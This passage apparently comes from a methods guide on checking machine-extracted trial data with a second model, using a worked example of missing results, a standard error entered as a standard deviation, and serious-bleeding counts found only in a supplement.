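|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Correct value | Present |
| One secondary outcome | Standard error entered as the standard deviation | Present |
| The other secondary outcome, page 8 | "Not reported" | Absent |
| Subgroup result by age | No row | Absent |
| Serious bleeding, in the supplement | No row | Absent |

A person can go straight to the three absent results and copy the numbers from the report. The check also catches the false "not reported" because the list was made from the article and gives page 8 as the source. The team has to tell the model that "not reported" counts as absent, since the form has a row for that outcome.

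A check for missing items won't flag a standard error entered as a standard deviation, because a value is present. To catch the mistake, the team needs to ask a separate question about each value, such as whether the article calls the number a standard deviation or a standard error.

The wording of the questions also matters for serious bleeding. If the machine had included those patients in a row for other adverse events, a model that looks for any mention of bleeding might answer "present". It is safer to ask whether the form gives the number of patients with serious bleeding in each arm.

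If the team uploads only the article, the second model's list will not include serious bleeding. The check will find the other two missing results and give no sign that anything else is wrong. The person who adds those two results may believe that the form is complete, when it still lacks the counts of patients who bled (30 and 12).
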